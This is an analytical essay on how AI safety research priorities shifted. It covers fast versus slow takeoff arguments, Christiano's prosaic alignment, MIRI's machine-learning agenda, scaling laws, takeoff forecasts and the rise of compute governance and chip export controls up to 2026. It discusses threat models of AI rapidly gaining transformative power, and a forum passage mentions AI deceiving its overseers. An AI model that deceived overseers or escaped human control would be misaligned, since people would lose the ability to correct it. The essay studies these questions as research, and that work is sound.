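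Neglectedness therefore supported two priorities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that technical researchers should prepare for a fast takeoff, because they would have the least help in that scenario. Baumann asked whether more people should do technical research at all, and noted that few were doing anything else. The two views are compatible, since technical researchers could prepare for a fast takeoff while other people prepared governments for a slow one.

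Baumann also had a leverage argument for the gradual scenario. If AI first spreads through the economy as many separate systems, those systems will shape whatever comes next, so people today can hope to influence only that first stage, even if a single dominant AI eventually emerges. He allowed one important exception to his argument about crowding, which is that safety techniques might stop working once AI passes some level of ability. In that case, even a great deal of ordinary safety work would not solve the problem.

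Vinding criticized the wager more directly in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* He thought people moved too quickly from believing that AI would dominate the future to concluding that they should do technical research on fast takeoffs. Some people justify this step by arguing that more is at stake when change is rapid. Vinding replied that a slow transition could also settle the world's values permanently, and that people might have a better chance of influencing it without doing accidental harm.

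He also questioned the case for concentrating on a single AI that gains most of the power. Influencing that system would matter more than influencing one among thousands, but people would have to identify it in advance. If five projects looked equally promising and work with the losers was useless, a person who picked one would have only a fifth of the expected influence of someone who knew the winner. Laws, institutions and shared values can affect many systems at once, so influence can be concentrated in a world with many AIs too.

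Vinding claimed only that a fast takeoff was far from obviously the better target, not that slow, widely shared growth was better. His objections weaken the claim that fast takeoffs have higher stakes and are easier to influence, but they do not answer Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main point, about how many other people would be working on each scenario. The difficulty of choosing the right system in advance does reduce the value of early work, just as a low chance of fit does in the break-even calculation.

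### The case for working on today's methods

Safety research would be more likely to fit later AI systems if researchers started from the AI that already existed. In November 2016, Paul Christiano proposed that this approach should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about safety problems that engineers could study in existing systems.

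Christiano called AI "prosaic" if it could match human behavior without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Developers might build such AI with known learning methods, enough computing power and a lot of adjustment. Prosaic AI alignment is work on making AI safe, assuming people will build it with methods much like today's machine learning.

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AI at more than 10%, and his argument didn't require it to be the most likely outcome. He thought researchers could start immediately, because the problem was already nearly as tractable as it would be once such AI existed. They would not know every detail of its design, but they could assume the most likely version of a critical detail. If that assumption had a 25% chance of being right, their work would have a 25% chance of being useful, so waiting to learn the detail would make them at most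 four times as effective.

He also thought much of the work would still be useful if he was wrong, because any AI that people built would probably use many of the same techniques.

Christiano used leverage reasoning too. Because extra work has diminishing returns, he guessed that an hour of alignment research would be perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years. Early AI would also be more likely to be prosaic. Suppose there is a 20% chance of AI within 15 years, and that half of early AI would be prosaic but only a tenth of later AI would be. The overall chance of prosaic AI is then 18%. If early AI counts ten times as much, prosaic AI deserves about 39% of the effort. Leverage reasoning could therefore lead people to prepare for the kind of AI that later arrived, if they applied it to early arrival instead of fast takeoff.

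Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that making prosaic AI safe was probably impossible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem is impossible to solve, and that their arguments were nowhere near rigorous enough. He added that if the problem was impossible, people needed to know early, because they would then have to rely on coordination to avoid a catastrophe.

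He thought developers would most likely train AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but the language models that followed get most of their knowledge by predicting text.

### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

MIRI had already begun to take current methods more seriously four years before GPT-3. MIRI (2016) announced in May that half its research team would spend most of its time, for at least a year, on what to do if methods similar to the machine learning of the time led to human-level AI. It made the change because, it said, recent progress had shown how powerful and general fairly simple neural networks could be.

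*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight problems. One was how to get a system to recognize when its training examples don't settle a question. If every picture of a tank in the training data was taken on a cloudy day, the system should ask for help with a tank in the sun. Another was how to help a person judge a system's work. Someone who rewards an AI for writing a good story may not notice that it copied the story, so the AI should also supply information that helps reveal this. Others were how to limit side effects and how to design a system that stops once it has done a task well enough.

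MIRI wrote in *New paper* (2016) that this agenda would help more if advanced AI came fairly soon and developed fairly directly from current methods. Agent foundations, which would keep the other half of the institute's time, made fewer assumptions about when or how AI would arrive and started with the least understood long-term problems. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a set of slides for an August workshop, that human-level AI might come within 20 years and that it was "useful to focus on these short timelines".

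This was still quite different from Christiano's proposal. MIRI still believed that safety would be much harder to achieve without a basic theory of reliable reasoning. Taylor and colleagues also wanted very strong guarantees, such as a guarantee that a system would make "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* focused on faults that researchers could test for in existing systems.

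MIRI also defended its usual approach on grounds of neglectedness. In August, MIRI (2016) said it focused on the parts of the problem that were poorly understood and fitted badly with academic and industry incentives, which it expected to be "almost entirely neglected" without MIRI. This is better evidence of leverage reasoning than Cotton-Barratt and Ord's remark, because it comes from the people doing the work. But MIRI used the argument to defend a kind of research, and did not mention the speed of takeoff.

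The machine-learning agenda made little progress. Jessica Taylor, who led it, explained why in a personal post from 2017, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. She had written about the problem of ambiguous training examples, but now thought that work was probably a dead end. She and her colleagues had only slightly clearer ideas about many of the other problems than before. She had also spent most of the period on other things, including a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. She thought this was mostly the right choice, but admitted that it made the official story "somewhat misleading". MIRI's announcement that half its time would go to machine learning therefore overstates how much work people did on it.

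Taylor's main explanation was that the problems were very hard. The team had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong sense of how to solve them. She preferred theory to experiments, but it was often unclear what mathematical statement would count as a solution. Good answers were easier to recognize in agent foundations, where researchers had made more progress. None of these reasons is about leverage. MIRI had judged machine learning important enough for half its effort, then found that the problems it had chosen did not suit its researchers' preferred methods.

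The agenda also soon lost two of its four authors. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left and that research priorities had shifted somewhat. By December, according to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), most of the agenda had become part of one of four branches of agent foundations, and recent work had focused heavily on decision theory. MIRI was also hiring engineers to try new ideas in software. It now thought that anyone from a small startup to a large international collaboration might build the first human-level AI, but it did not expect most designs to be fixable afterwards without years of delay. It hoped to persuade leading developers to choose designs that were easier to understand. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* by abramdemski (2024), who lost his job there.

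## Language models and the move to research on existing systems, 2018 to 2023

MIRI's machine-learning agenda was winding down just as current methods became much harder to dismiss. OpenAI released the language model GPT in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 kept a basic design from early 2018 but had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training), 117 times as many as GPT-2.

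GPT-2 had surprised people with how well it wrote. GPT-3 could also learn a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text from the internet.

### Why larger networks did better

Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how much a language model gains from size. They trained networks with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. If a network had enough text to learn from, its loss *L* depended on its number of parameters *N* in a very regular way:

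$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, whether the network starts with a million or a billion, so a network 117 times larger should have a loss about 30% lower. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and for computing power, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Ten times as much computing power cut the loss by about 11% when each budget was used as well as possible.

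The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. At least for this family of networks, this was evidence against Yudkowsky's old view that progress would depend much more on clever design than on hardware.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen followed a model through its training to explain why better text prediction would produce more than fluent text. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits of information to identify each one. Once it has learned which letters are common, it needs about 5, and once it can spell, 3 or 4. Its sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, while humans need about 0.7.

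The later gains in prediction are tiny, but they require more understanding. Suppose a model guesses whether to call Janelle "he" or "she". Any reader would notice a wrong guess, but guessing adds less than 0.02 bits per character to the model's loss. To remove the remaining errors, a model has to keep track of who is alive, what happens to ice cream in a freezer and what one character knows about another's plans.

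Gwern had thought this argument was logically sound but hadn't believed it, since learning those things might have required more text than exists or networks far too large to build. GPT-3 persuaded him because its loss stayed on the predicted curve well beyond the sizes Kaplan's team had tested.

The curve was much less useful for predicting what a model would be able to do. Gwern thought nothing in the standard test scores would have led anyone to expect GPT-3's range of abilities, and he knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, when such abilities would appear. A safety researcher in early 2020 could have forecast the loss of a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2, but not whether it would write working programs. Abilities are still hard to predict. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that as models grow, some abilities improve steadily while others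 level off or get worse. There was also no theory that could predict the scaling laws' exponents until Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived the exponent for the amount of training text.

### Who had expected it

The scaling hypothesis, as Gwern describes it, holds that simple networks become intelligent if people make them large enough and train them on varied enough data. He credits a handful of people with believing it early, including Moravec, who estimated in the late 1990s that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei at OpenAI. By his own account, Gwern was highly skeptical when he first took an interest in AI in 2004, and as late as 2020 he had expected the gains from scaling to be fading by the time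 networks reached 100 billion parameters.

The organizations with the most hardware had not expected it either. In Gwern's account, Google Brain was too focused on practical products to try anything so speculative. DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, expected to reproduce the brain's abilities one module at a time, with a new algorithm for each. GPT-3 took only about twice as much computing power as OpenAI's estimate for DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, so a lack of money had not held DeepMind back.

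It is hard to blame the AI safety field as a whole for missing language models, because few specialists saw them coming and some of those who did were close to the field. Richard Ngo remembered that when he visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018, Christiano was optimistic about language. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. He counted GPT-3 as some evidence for Amodei's view but still doubted that a much larger GPT would match a human.

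### The complaint of July 2020

Some people, including Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, thought GPT-3 had exposed a mistake in the field's priorities. In late July 2020, Jones argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that companies already had the means to build something far more powerful but hadn't realized it. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and $10 million in labor, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development. He feared projects a hundred times larger within months.

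In the comments on his post, Jones added that "a lot of AI safety people have missed the mark". Much of their work seemed to him likely to "help make a hypothetical kind of AI safe" rather than the prosaic kind that companies were building. He thought worst-case worries had shaped this work, especially the fear that something harmless-looking would begin to improve itself.

Jones was not well placed to say why earlier researchers had made their choices, because by his own account, anxiety about AI had first appeared in his diary on June 3 of that year. He also saw a weakness in the complaint and compared it to a "peso problem". Economists use the term when people prepare for a rare disaster that doesn't happen during the period under study, which makes their preparations look irrational. Similarly, research on a sudden takeoff could look wasteful in 2020 because none had happened by then.

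A reply under *Are we in an AI overhang?* listed four reasons why someone might reasonably continue to work on other kinds of AI:

- They might think prosaic AI so hard to make safe that their work could only help if AI took a long time to arrive, even if they expected it soon.
- Changing fields might make them less productive for years.
- They might think prosaic AI less likely than Jones did.
- They might not see any useful project to start on.

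Only the first is leverage reasoning. It favors late AI over early AI because the likelier case looks hopeless, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord's version favors early AI because many others will work on the likelier case.

The productivity lost by changing fields can justify delaying a switch. The reply suggested a factor of 0.6. If this means that a researcher who switches does 60% as much as before, and each kind of research helps only with its own kind of AI, then switching is worthwhile only if prosaic AI is more than 62.5% likely. A researcher could therefore think prosaic AI more likely than not and still be right not to switch. This doesn't apply to newcomers, who have no specialty to give up.

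Another reader imagined a small organization in 2010 that worked on the safety of larger versions of that year's AI systems. Much of its research would have led nowhere, but it might still have produced concrete results early, attracted talented people and money, and moved on to neural networks once they began to outperform other methods. It might instead have become a laughingstock by 2015 and discredited the subject. A third reader thought such a group could at least have built collections of human judgments for testing AI systems, since good test sets remain useful for years after the methods change.

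The same argument came up in another forum discussion, where a reader complained that safety researchers wrote about an AI's goals and its attempts to deceive, and that none of this seemed to describe GPT-3. Someone replied that GPT-3 was too weak to show the problems the field was preparing for, and that a body of work on prosaic AI already existed. They added that some agent foundations research also applied, because mathematical work on ideal predictors suggested that a sufficiently powerful text predictor could be dangerous.

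That is a fair defense of the ideas, but it doesn't answer Jones's complaint about how effort was divided. His forecast held up less well than that complaint. Nine months later he called his post "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears, because no project a hundred times larger had appeared or seemed close. He later recruited engineers for Anthropic, which develops language models and studies their safety. Google's laboratories did change course, but more slowly than he had feared. Two years after the post, Gwern commented beneath it that both laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling.

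### Whether weaker AI would change the world first

A sudden takeoff began to seem less plausible if capable AI would come from steadily enlarging known systems. Christiano had made a general argument against a sudden takeoff in February 2018. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be very fast compared with normal economic growth.

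Christiano reasoned that because many people are trying to make AI as useful as they can, somebody will probably build a slightly worse but still very valuable system before anyone builds one that can transform the world. Such progress is continuous, meaning it has no large sudden jumps, but it can still be quick. Christiano thought people who expected such jumps imagined powerful AI arriving in a world much like that of 2018, whereas he expected weaker AI to have drastically changed the world by then.

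The main evidence against Christiano's view came from evolution. Humans have brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but vastly better technology, which suggests that a modest increase in brain size can cross a threshold and greatly increase ability. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for making technology, and that progress was rapid once it began to select for something close to that. AI developers are always selecting for usefulness, so he didn't expect them to miss such a large improvement.

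One reader objected to Christiano's argument by pointing out that John von Neumann was far better at mathematics and science than other people, though his brain was about the same size. Christiano answered that his argument also applied to differences between people, though a little less strongly, because evolution had come closer to optimizing humans for technical ability than it had with chimpanzees. Another reader suggested that researchers might find a fundamentally faster algorithm for a crucial step and get a hundredfold gain overnight. Christiano said that common examples with real economic impact would change his mind a great deal. The reader could offer only one example, from unpublished research with little commercial promise.

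The most useful exchange for people choosing what to work on was about whether a slow or a fast takeoff would be easier to survive. A reader argued that a slow takeoff could be worse because safe AI systems would have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. Christiano agreed that neither was simply easier, writing that some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast.

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this directly in September 2021. Part of the debate was about Go, where DeepMind's programs had seemed to arrive without warning. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, so it had made 16 years' progress in about five. Some of that came from better hardware, and the rating method probably exaggerated the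 gap. Christiano first conceded that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of the trend, then raised his estimate to about ten.

That was a substantial concession. Christiano argued that one well-funded team could leap ahead in Go because hardly anyone had been investing in it. He expected fewer surprises from an industry where many companies spent billions on the same goal, as they did with semiconductors. Yudkowsky doubted that investment makes progress smooth so reliably. Financial markets have far more participants than AI does, and they still move suddenly when news that some people already knew becomes impossible to ignore.

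Yudkowsky also expected AI to have little economic effect until it could do without humans altogether. He compared GPT-3 to a car that drives itself well in 99% of situations and is therefore almost worthless. He also argued that an inventor with 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism does not get 95% of the impact, or even 10%. Christiano thought the problem was simply that GPT-3 was still "really dumb", which more training could fix.

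He wanted a prediction that people could check before the dangerous AI arrived, but Yudkowsky's view yielded few. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that he was not supposed to know which abilities would come before human-level AI, except in rare cases. This made his view hard to refute, and it also meant that the success of GPT-3 gave people little reason to adopt it.

### A gradual takeoff in three years

In January 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) built a model of Christiano's side of the argument. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He measured progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software improvements.

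Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first. The effective compute used in the largest training runs would probably grow more than fivefold each year during this transition, and might grow a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years at the lower rate and 2 years at the higher one. Growth would speed up because investors would spend more and AI would do more of the research. Davidson estimated that AI's contribution to research would make the transition about 2.5 times shorter.

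He gave these probabilities, on the assumption that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff takes less than | Best guess | If training full human-level AI needs 100,000 times less compute | If measured by AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

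Davidson called the numbers "not robust". The last column shows a slower transition because he expected AI to automate its own research before the rest of the economy, so the period being measured starts earlier. He thought AI far beyond human ability would probably follow within another year unless people chose to slow down.

Scott Alexander, who explained the model on his blog Astral Codex Ten, regretted having called this kind of forecast a "slow takeoff". He also noted that the model left out MIRI's worry that someone would discover a method much better than deep learning (the training of large neural networks), which would make estimates based on computing power irrelevant. Davidson acknowledged that possibility but had mostly assumed it would not happen. The result also depends on whether AI researchers would spend their time waiting for new chips and long training runs. With conservative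 settings, the model no longer shows explosive progress.

Davidson's model included a guess that investors would become seriously interested in AI around 2034. That guess was out of date within months, and in 2023 Astral Codex Ten was already calling it far too late. The early surge of interest fits Christiano's view that the world will change before the most powerful AI arrives, but it doesn't settle whether the last stage of AI development will be gradual.

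Davidson's figures also complicate the earlier case for preparing first for a fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define a takeoff that lasts months as fast, and Davidson gave a 25% chance to one of less than a year, though he argued for a gradual takeoff. Under two of the three sets of assumptions worked through above, that chance would be enough to justify putting the next unit of effort into preparing for a fast takeoff. But those calculations were based on a slow takeoff attracting a hundred times as much help as a fast one. If "slow" means three years, there may not be time to train many new researchers, so the two scenarios differ much less in leverage than people assumed in 2014.

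### Dating the shift in research

The growth of research on existing systems is easier to show than the date when it overtook other safety research. The best early count is in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), for which Kirchner and colleagues collected the field's publications. They found that the field was growing fast and that several subfields were developing at once. The number of articles on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, rose rapidly from 2012 to 2022. The team's shorter account, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, adds that an apparent recent fall in preprints was spurious.

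They also used software to sort the articles by wording, which produced five clusters. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes them. One covers systems, usually trained by reinforcement learning, that act in real or simulated environments. Another, "tool alignment", covers systems that classify or generate things, including language models. A third combines agent foundations with other theoretical work, and the remaining two cover governance and the study of human values. By mid-2022, two of the five clusters dealt largely with systems that people could already build and test. The clusters do not show how many people worked on each, or how the balance had changed since GPT-3.

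The rest of AI research was hardly quicker to take up language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted papers at five leading conferences. Papers on language models went from almost none in 2017 to about 1,296 in 2025, and overtook papers on reinforcement learning only during 2024. Papers on reinforcement learning also grew, from about 138 to 1,202, partly, it seems, because researchers began to use it to train language models. Safety researchers who had studied reinforcement learning because they expected AI to be built that way could therefore still use their skills.

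The safety field's move to research on existing systems is best dated to between 2020 and 2022. In July 2020, Jones could still complain that much of the work suited a hypothetical AI, but two years later work on existing systems was a recognized part of the field. By the time McLean did his interviews, many of the people he spoke to expected human-level AI to come from something like the language models of the time, though nobody from MIRI was among them.

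How late the field moved to research on existing systems depends on when the evidence became good enough. The move came at most two years after the scaling laws of January 2020, which is quick for a change of research direction, but four to six years after Christiano's proposal of November 2016. The longer delay deserves criticism, because Christiano's argument did not require anyone to foresee GPT-3.

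## Computing power as something to regulate, 2018 to 2026

If AI improves mainly because companies train it on more hardware, anyone who controls the hardware has some control over AI. "Compute" is short for computing power, and compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centers that companies need to train and run it.

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, published nearly two years before OpenAI's scaling laws, Hwang (2018) complained that many analyses of AI's effects on society contained little about hardware. A 2016 White House report, for example, mentioned more powerful computers only in passing, as one of three causes of recent progress. Hwang thought hardware was a useful but overlooked policy tool because its production is more centralized and easier to monitor than software or data. He expected export controls to play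 a significant role.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Someone who steals an algorithm can copy it any number of times, and the original owner still has it. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one place, and nobody else can use it while one person is using all of it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report by Sastry, Heim and 17 colleagues, gave four reasons why AI chips are a good target for regulation. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power. Governments can stop particular buyers from getting chips. Officials can count chips and measure how fast they are. Very few companies can make them.

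Lennart Heim, one of the report's lead authors, had explained the last point to Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A rule that the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan all enforced would therefore cover most of these chips. Heim warned that the industry might not always be so concentrated, though he didn't expect this to change soon.

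Such a rule could leave ordinary computers alone. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance?*, AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022.

### Monitoring, allocation and enforcement

A cloud company already knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because it bills them for this. That is enough to work out the largest model a customer could have trained. Suppose each chip does $10^{14}$ useful operations a second. There are about $1.6 \times 10^{7}$ seconds in six months, so 5,000 chips could do

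$$5{,}000 \times 10^{14} \times 1.6 \times 10^{7} = 8 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

This is close to the roughly $10^{25}$ operations used to train GPT-4. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that regulators require cloud companies to identify any customer who rents that much computing power, as banks must identify their customers. The rule would probably cover few customers. Heim guessed in 2023 that fewer than 30 organizations in the world were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time.

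The customer's bill doesn't show how they used the chips, such as whether they trained one large model or ten small ones. But Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 19-author report, that a data center serving users has constant internet traffic, while one training a model mostly reads data stored on site. A provider could often tell the two apart without looking at the customer's work.

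Governments can also decide who gets compute. They might give it to university researchers or clean energy projects. More ambitiously, a group of governments could buy a large reserve of compute and use it to adjust how much is available to everyone else, speeding up or slowing down AI progress as a whole.

Regulators could enforce a limit on large models by requiring chips that connect at high speed to only a small number of others. These chips would be useful for small jobs but not for training a leading model, which takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Nobody had built such a chip when Heim and colleagues described the idea in 2024.

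### Limits of controlling hardware

Better algorithms reduce the hardware a given model requires. If the estimated 44-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2019 happened again, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take about $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ in seven years, and many more people could afford it. Wiblin thought someone might be able to train a dangerous model on a home computer within a decade or two.

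Heim accepted that controlling hardware only buys time. But the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, it would grow about 16,000-fold in the same seven years, far more than the gain in efficiency. A few companies would probably still build the most capable models first, and regulators could watch those companies while everyone else prepared for others to catch up.

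Some dangerous models may never need much computing power to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations to train, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total. A limit on training computation low enough to cover a harmful model of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

Another weakness of export controls is that a company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in another country. Heim thought that renting could also help regulators, because a data center can cut off a dangerous customer at any time, while a chip that has left the country is hard to take back. Renting helps regulators only if the data center has to follow the rules.

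Governments could also abuse these powers. Heim and colleagues warned that compute governance could invade people's privacy and entrench authoritarian regimes, and wrote that "some things are better ungoverned".

### Research on compute before and after 2022

As early as 2014, MIRI had studied where the world's computing power was. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list* includes that study with a note, written years later, that he would like someone to update it. The list's section on the case for compute governance starts with an essay from 2020.

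The field funded work on computing power before most of its researchers took up the subject. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In 2020 the center published reports on AI chips and on the parts of the supply chain that the United States and its allies controlled. In its review of 2022, CSET said it had contributed to discussions of export controls that May and July, before the US government acted in October. The July contribution was partly a warning that controls could hurt American industry, as earlier restrictions on satellites had.

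Much less work treated compute as a way to make AI safer. Heim (2021), an electrical engineer who wanted to find out whether the topic suited him, spent about 300 hours on *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts that became one of the subject's standard introductions. It seemed to him that people in AI governance agreed more about compute than about most other topics, because they wanted to keep it from less cautious developers. But he found little research on trends in compute, perhaps because companies rarely published how much they used.

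The whole field of AI governance was still small a year later. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* gave a mean estimate of 151 full-time-equivalent staff working on governance and strategy, with a range of 51 to 359. It did not give a separate figure for compute. If a tenth of that work was on compute, it amounted to about 15 full-time staff.

The subject grew quickly after that. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours had once listed AI hardware among ideas outside its priority paths, but by 2023 it rated the field "recommended" in *AI hardware*. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, researchers from four organizations, criticized a British government review of computing for neglecting the topic. GovAI, the institute where Heim had worked, listed compute governance among its core research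 areas in its *Annual Report 2024*.

### Export controls and training thresholds

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The government's three stated reasons were China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, its military use of AI, and its use of AI to violate human rights, rather than a fear that AI would escape human control.

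The original rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Heim explained that a limit on speed alone would also have covered gaming chips and, within a few years, ordinary laptops. Nvidia responded with a version of its chip that was just as fast but exchanged only about 400 gigabytes a second, so it could keep selling to China. Heim thought training on this version would be only 10% to 30% less efficient.

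In October 2023 the government dropped the test of connection speed. It also extended the controls on chipmaking machines to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Heim expected such controls to matter more over time. Once chips outside China have doubled in speed four times, a Chinese company still using the old ones would need 16 times as many to keep up, even if models stopped growing.

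President Biden's executive order on AI, also from October 2023, required American companies to tell the government about any model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was $10^{23}$, which was still too high to cover a model the size of AlphaFold 2. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

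The European Union set its threshold at $10^{25}$ operations in the AI Act of 2024. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than this poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. Such thresholds are easy to apply but go out of date quickly, and Heim and colleagues recommended reviewing them regularly.

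In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted certain safety and security measures. Heim had made a similar proposal in 2023, to send chips only to countries that would enforce rules on their use. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it repealed most of it in November 2026.

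American policy towards China has since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had presumed it would refuse licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents, but it now reviews applications case by case. Among other conditions, exporters must show that the chips' total processing power will not exceed half of what goes to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In May BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licenses, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

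Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells Chinese customers computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the export restrictions, according to BIS (2026).

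Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that already supply more than this have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because someone might send them on to China.

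### How late the field was

By 2018, the growth of training compute had given the field good reason to study hardware. In May of that year, two months after Hwang's paper, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Heim's series came three years later. The field's largest funder acted sooner, with the CSET grant, but CSET studied national security and left most of the work on overseeing training runs to others.

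Heim's own forecast was too cautious about timing. In 2021 he thought it "somewhat likely" that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly "within the next decades", and the October controls arrived about a year later.

The field was ahead of governments on export controls, but only barely on training thresholds. CSET published its work on the supply chain two years before the controls. Egan and Heim released their proposal for overseeing compute on October 20, 2023, ten days before Biden signed his executive order, and the 19-author report followed in February 2024.

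The scenario has also only partly materialized. The European threshold addresses dangers from the models themselves, but the American controls that have lasted are mostly about rivalry with China. These controls may still reduce other risks, for example by limiting how many developers can compete at the frontier, which was one reason Heim gave for supporting them.

The effect of the delay is hard to estimate. Heim used to say that compute governance was happening "without a lot of knowledge", and more specialists might have spotted the problem with connection speeds before Nvidia took advantage of it. But Biden's order and the AI Diffusion Rule ended because a new president opposed them, and earlier research would probably not have saved either.

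### Reasons for the delay

Yudkowsky's view that algorithms mattered much more than hardware would explain why the field paid so little attention at first. If a dangerous AI could run on a desktop computer, controlling data centers would do little to prevent it. That reason weakened after 2012 and had little force after the scaling laws of 2020. Some doubt was still reasonable, and Hwang himself warned that AI might learn to manage with fewer examples and less computing power. He added that worries about access to chips could encourage researchers to work on reducing those requirements.

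Doubt that governments would act may also have contributed. Some of McLean's interviewees said the field had long treated policy as a dead end, although by the time of the interviews they knew that governments had become active. This explanation doesn't fit the people who wrote about compute, since Hwang and Heim both expected export controls.

A shortage of expertise is a simpler explanation for the neglect after 2018. In 2021, Heim was still urging more people to specialize in AI hardware, and researchers who wanted to study trends in compute first had to collect the data themselves. The neglect wasn't limited to the safety field, since Hwang's 2018 complaint covered reports by governments, civil society groups and academics.

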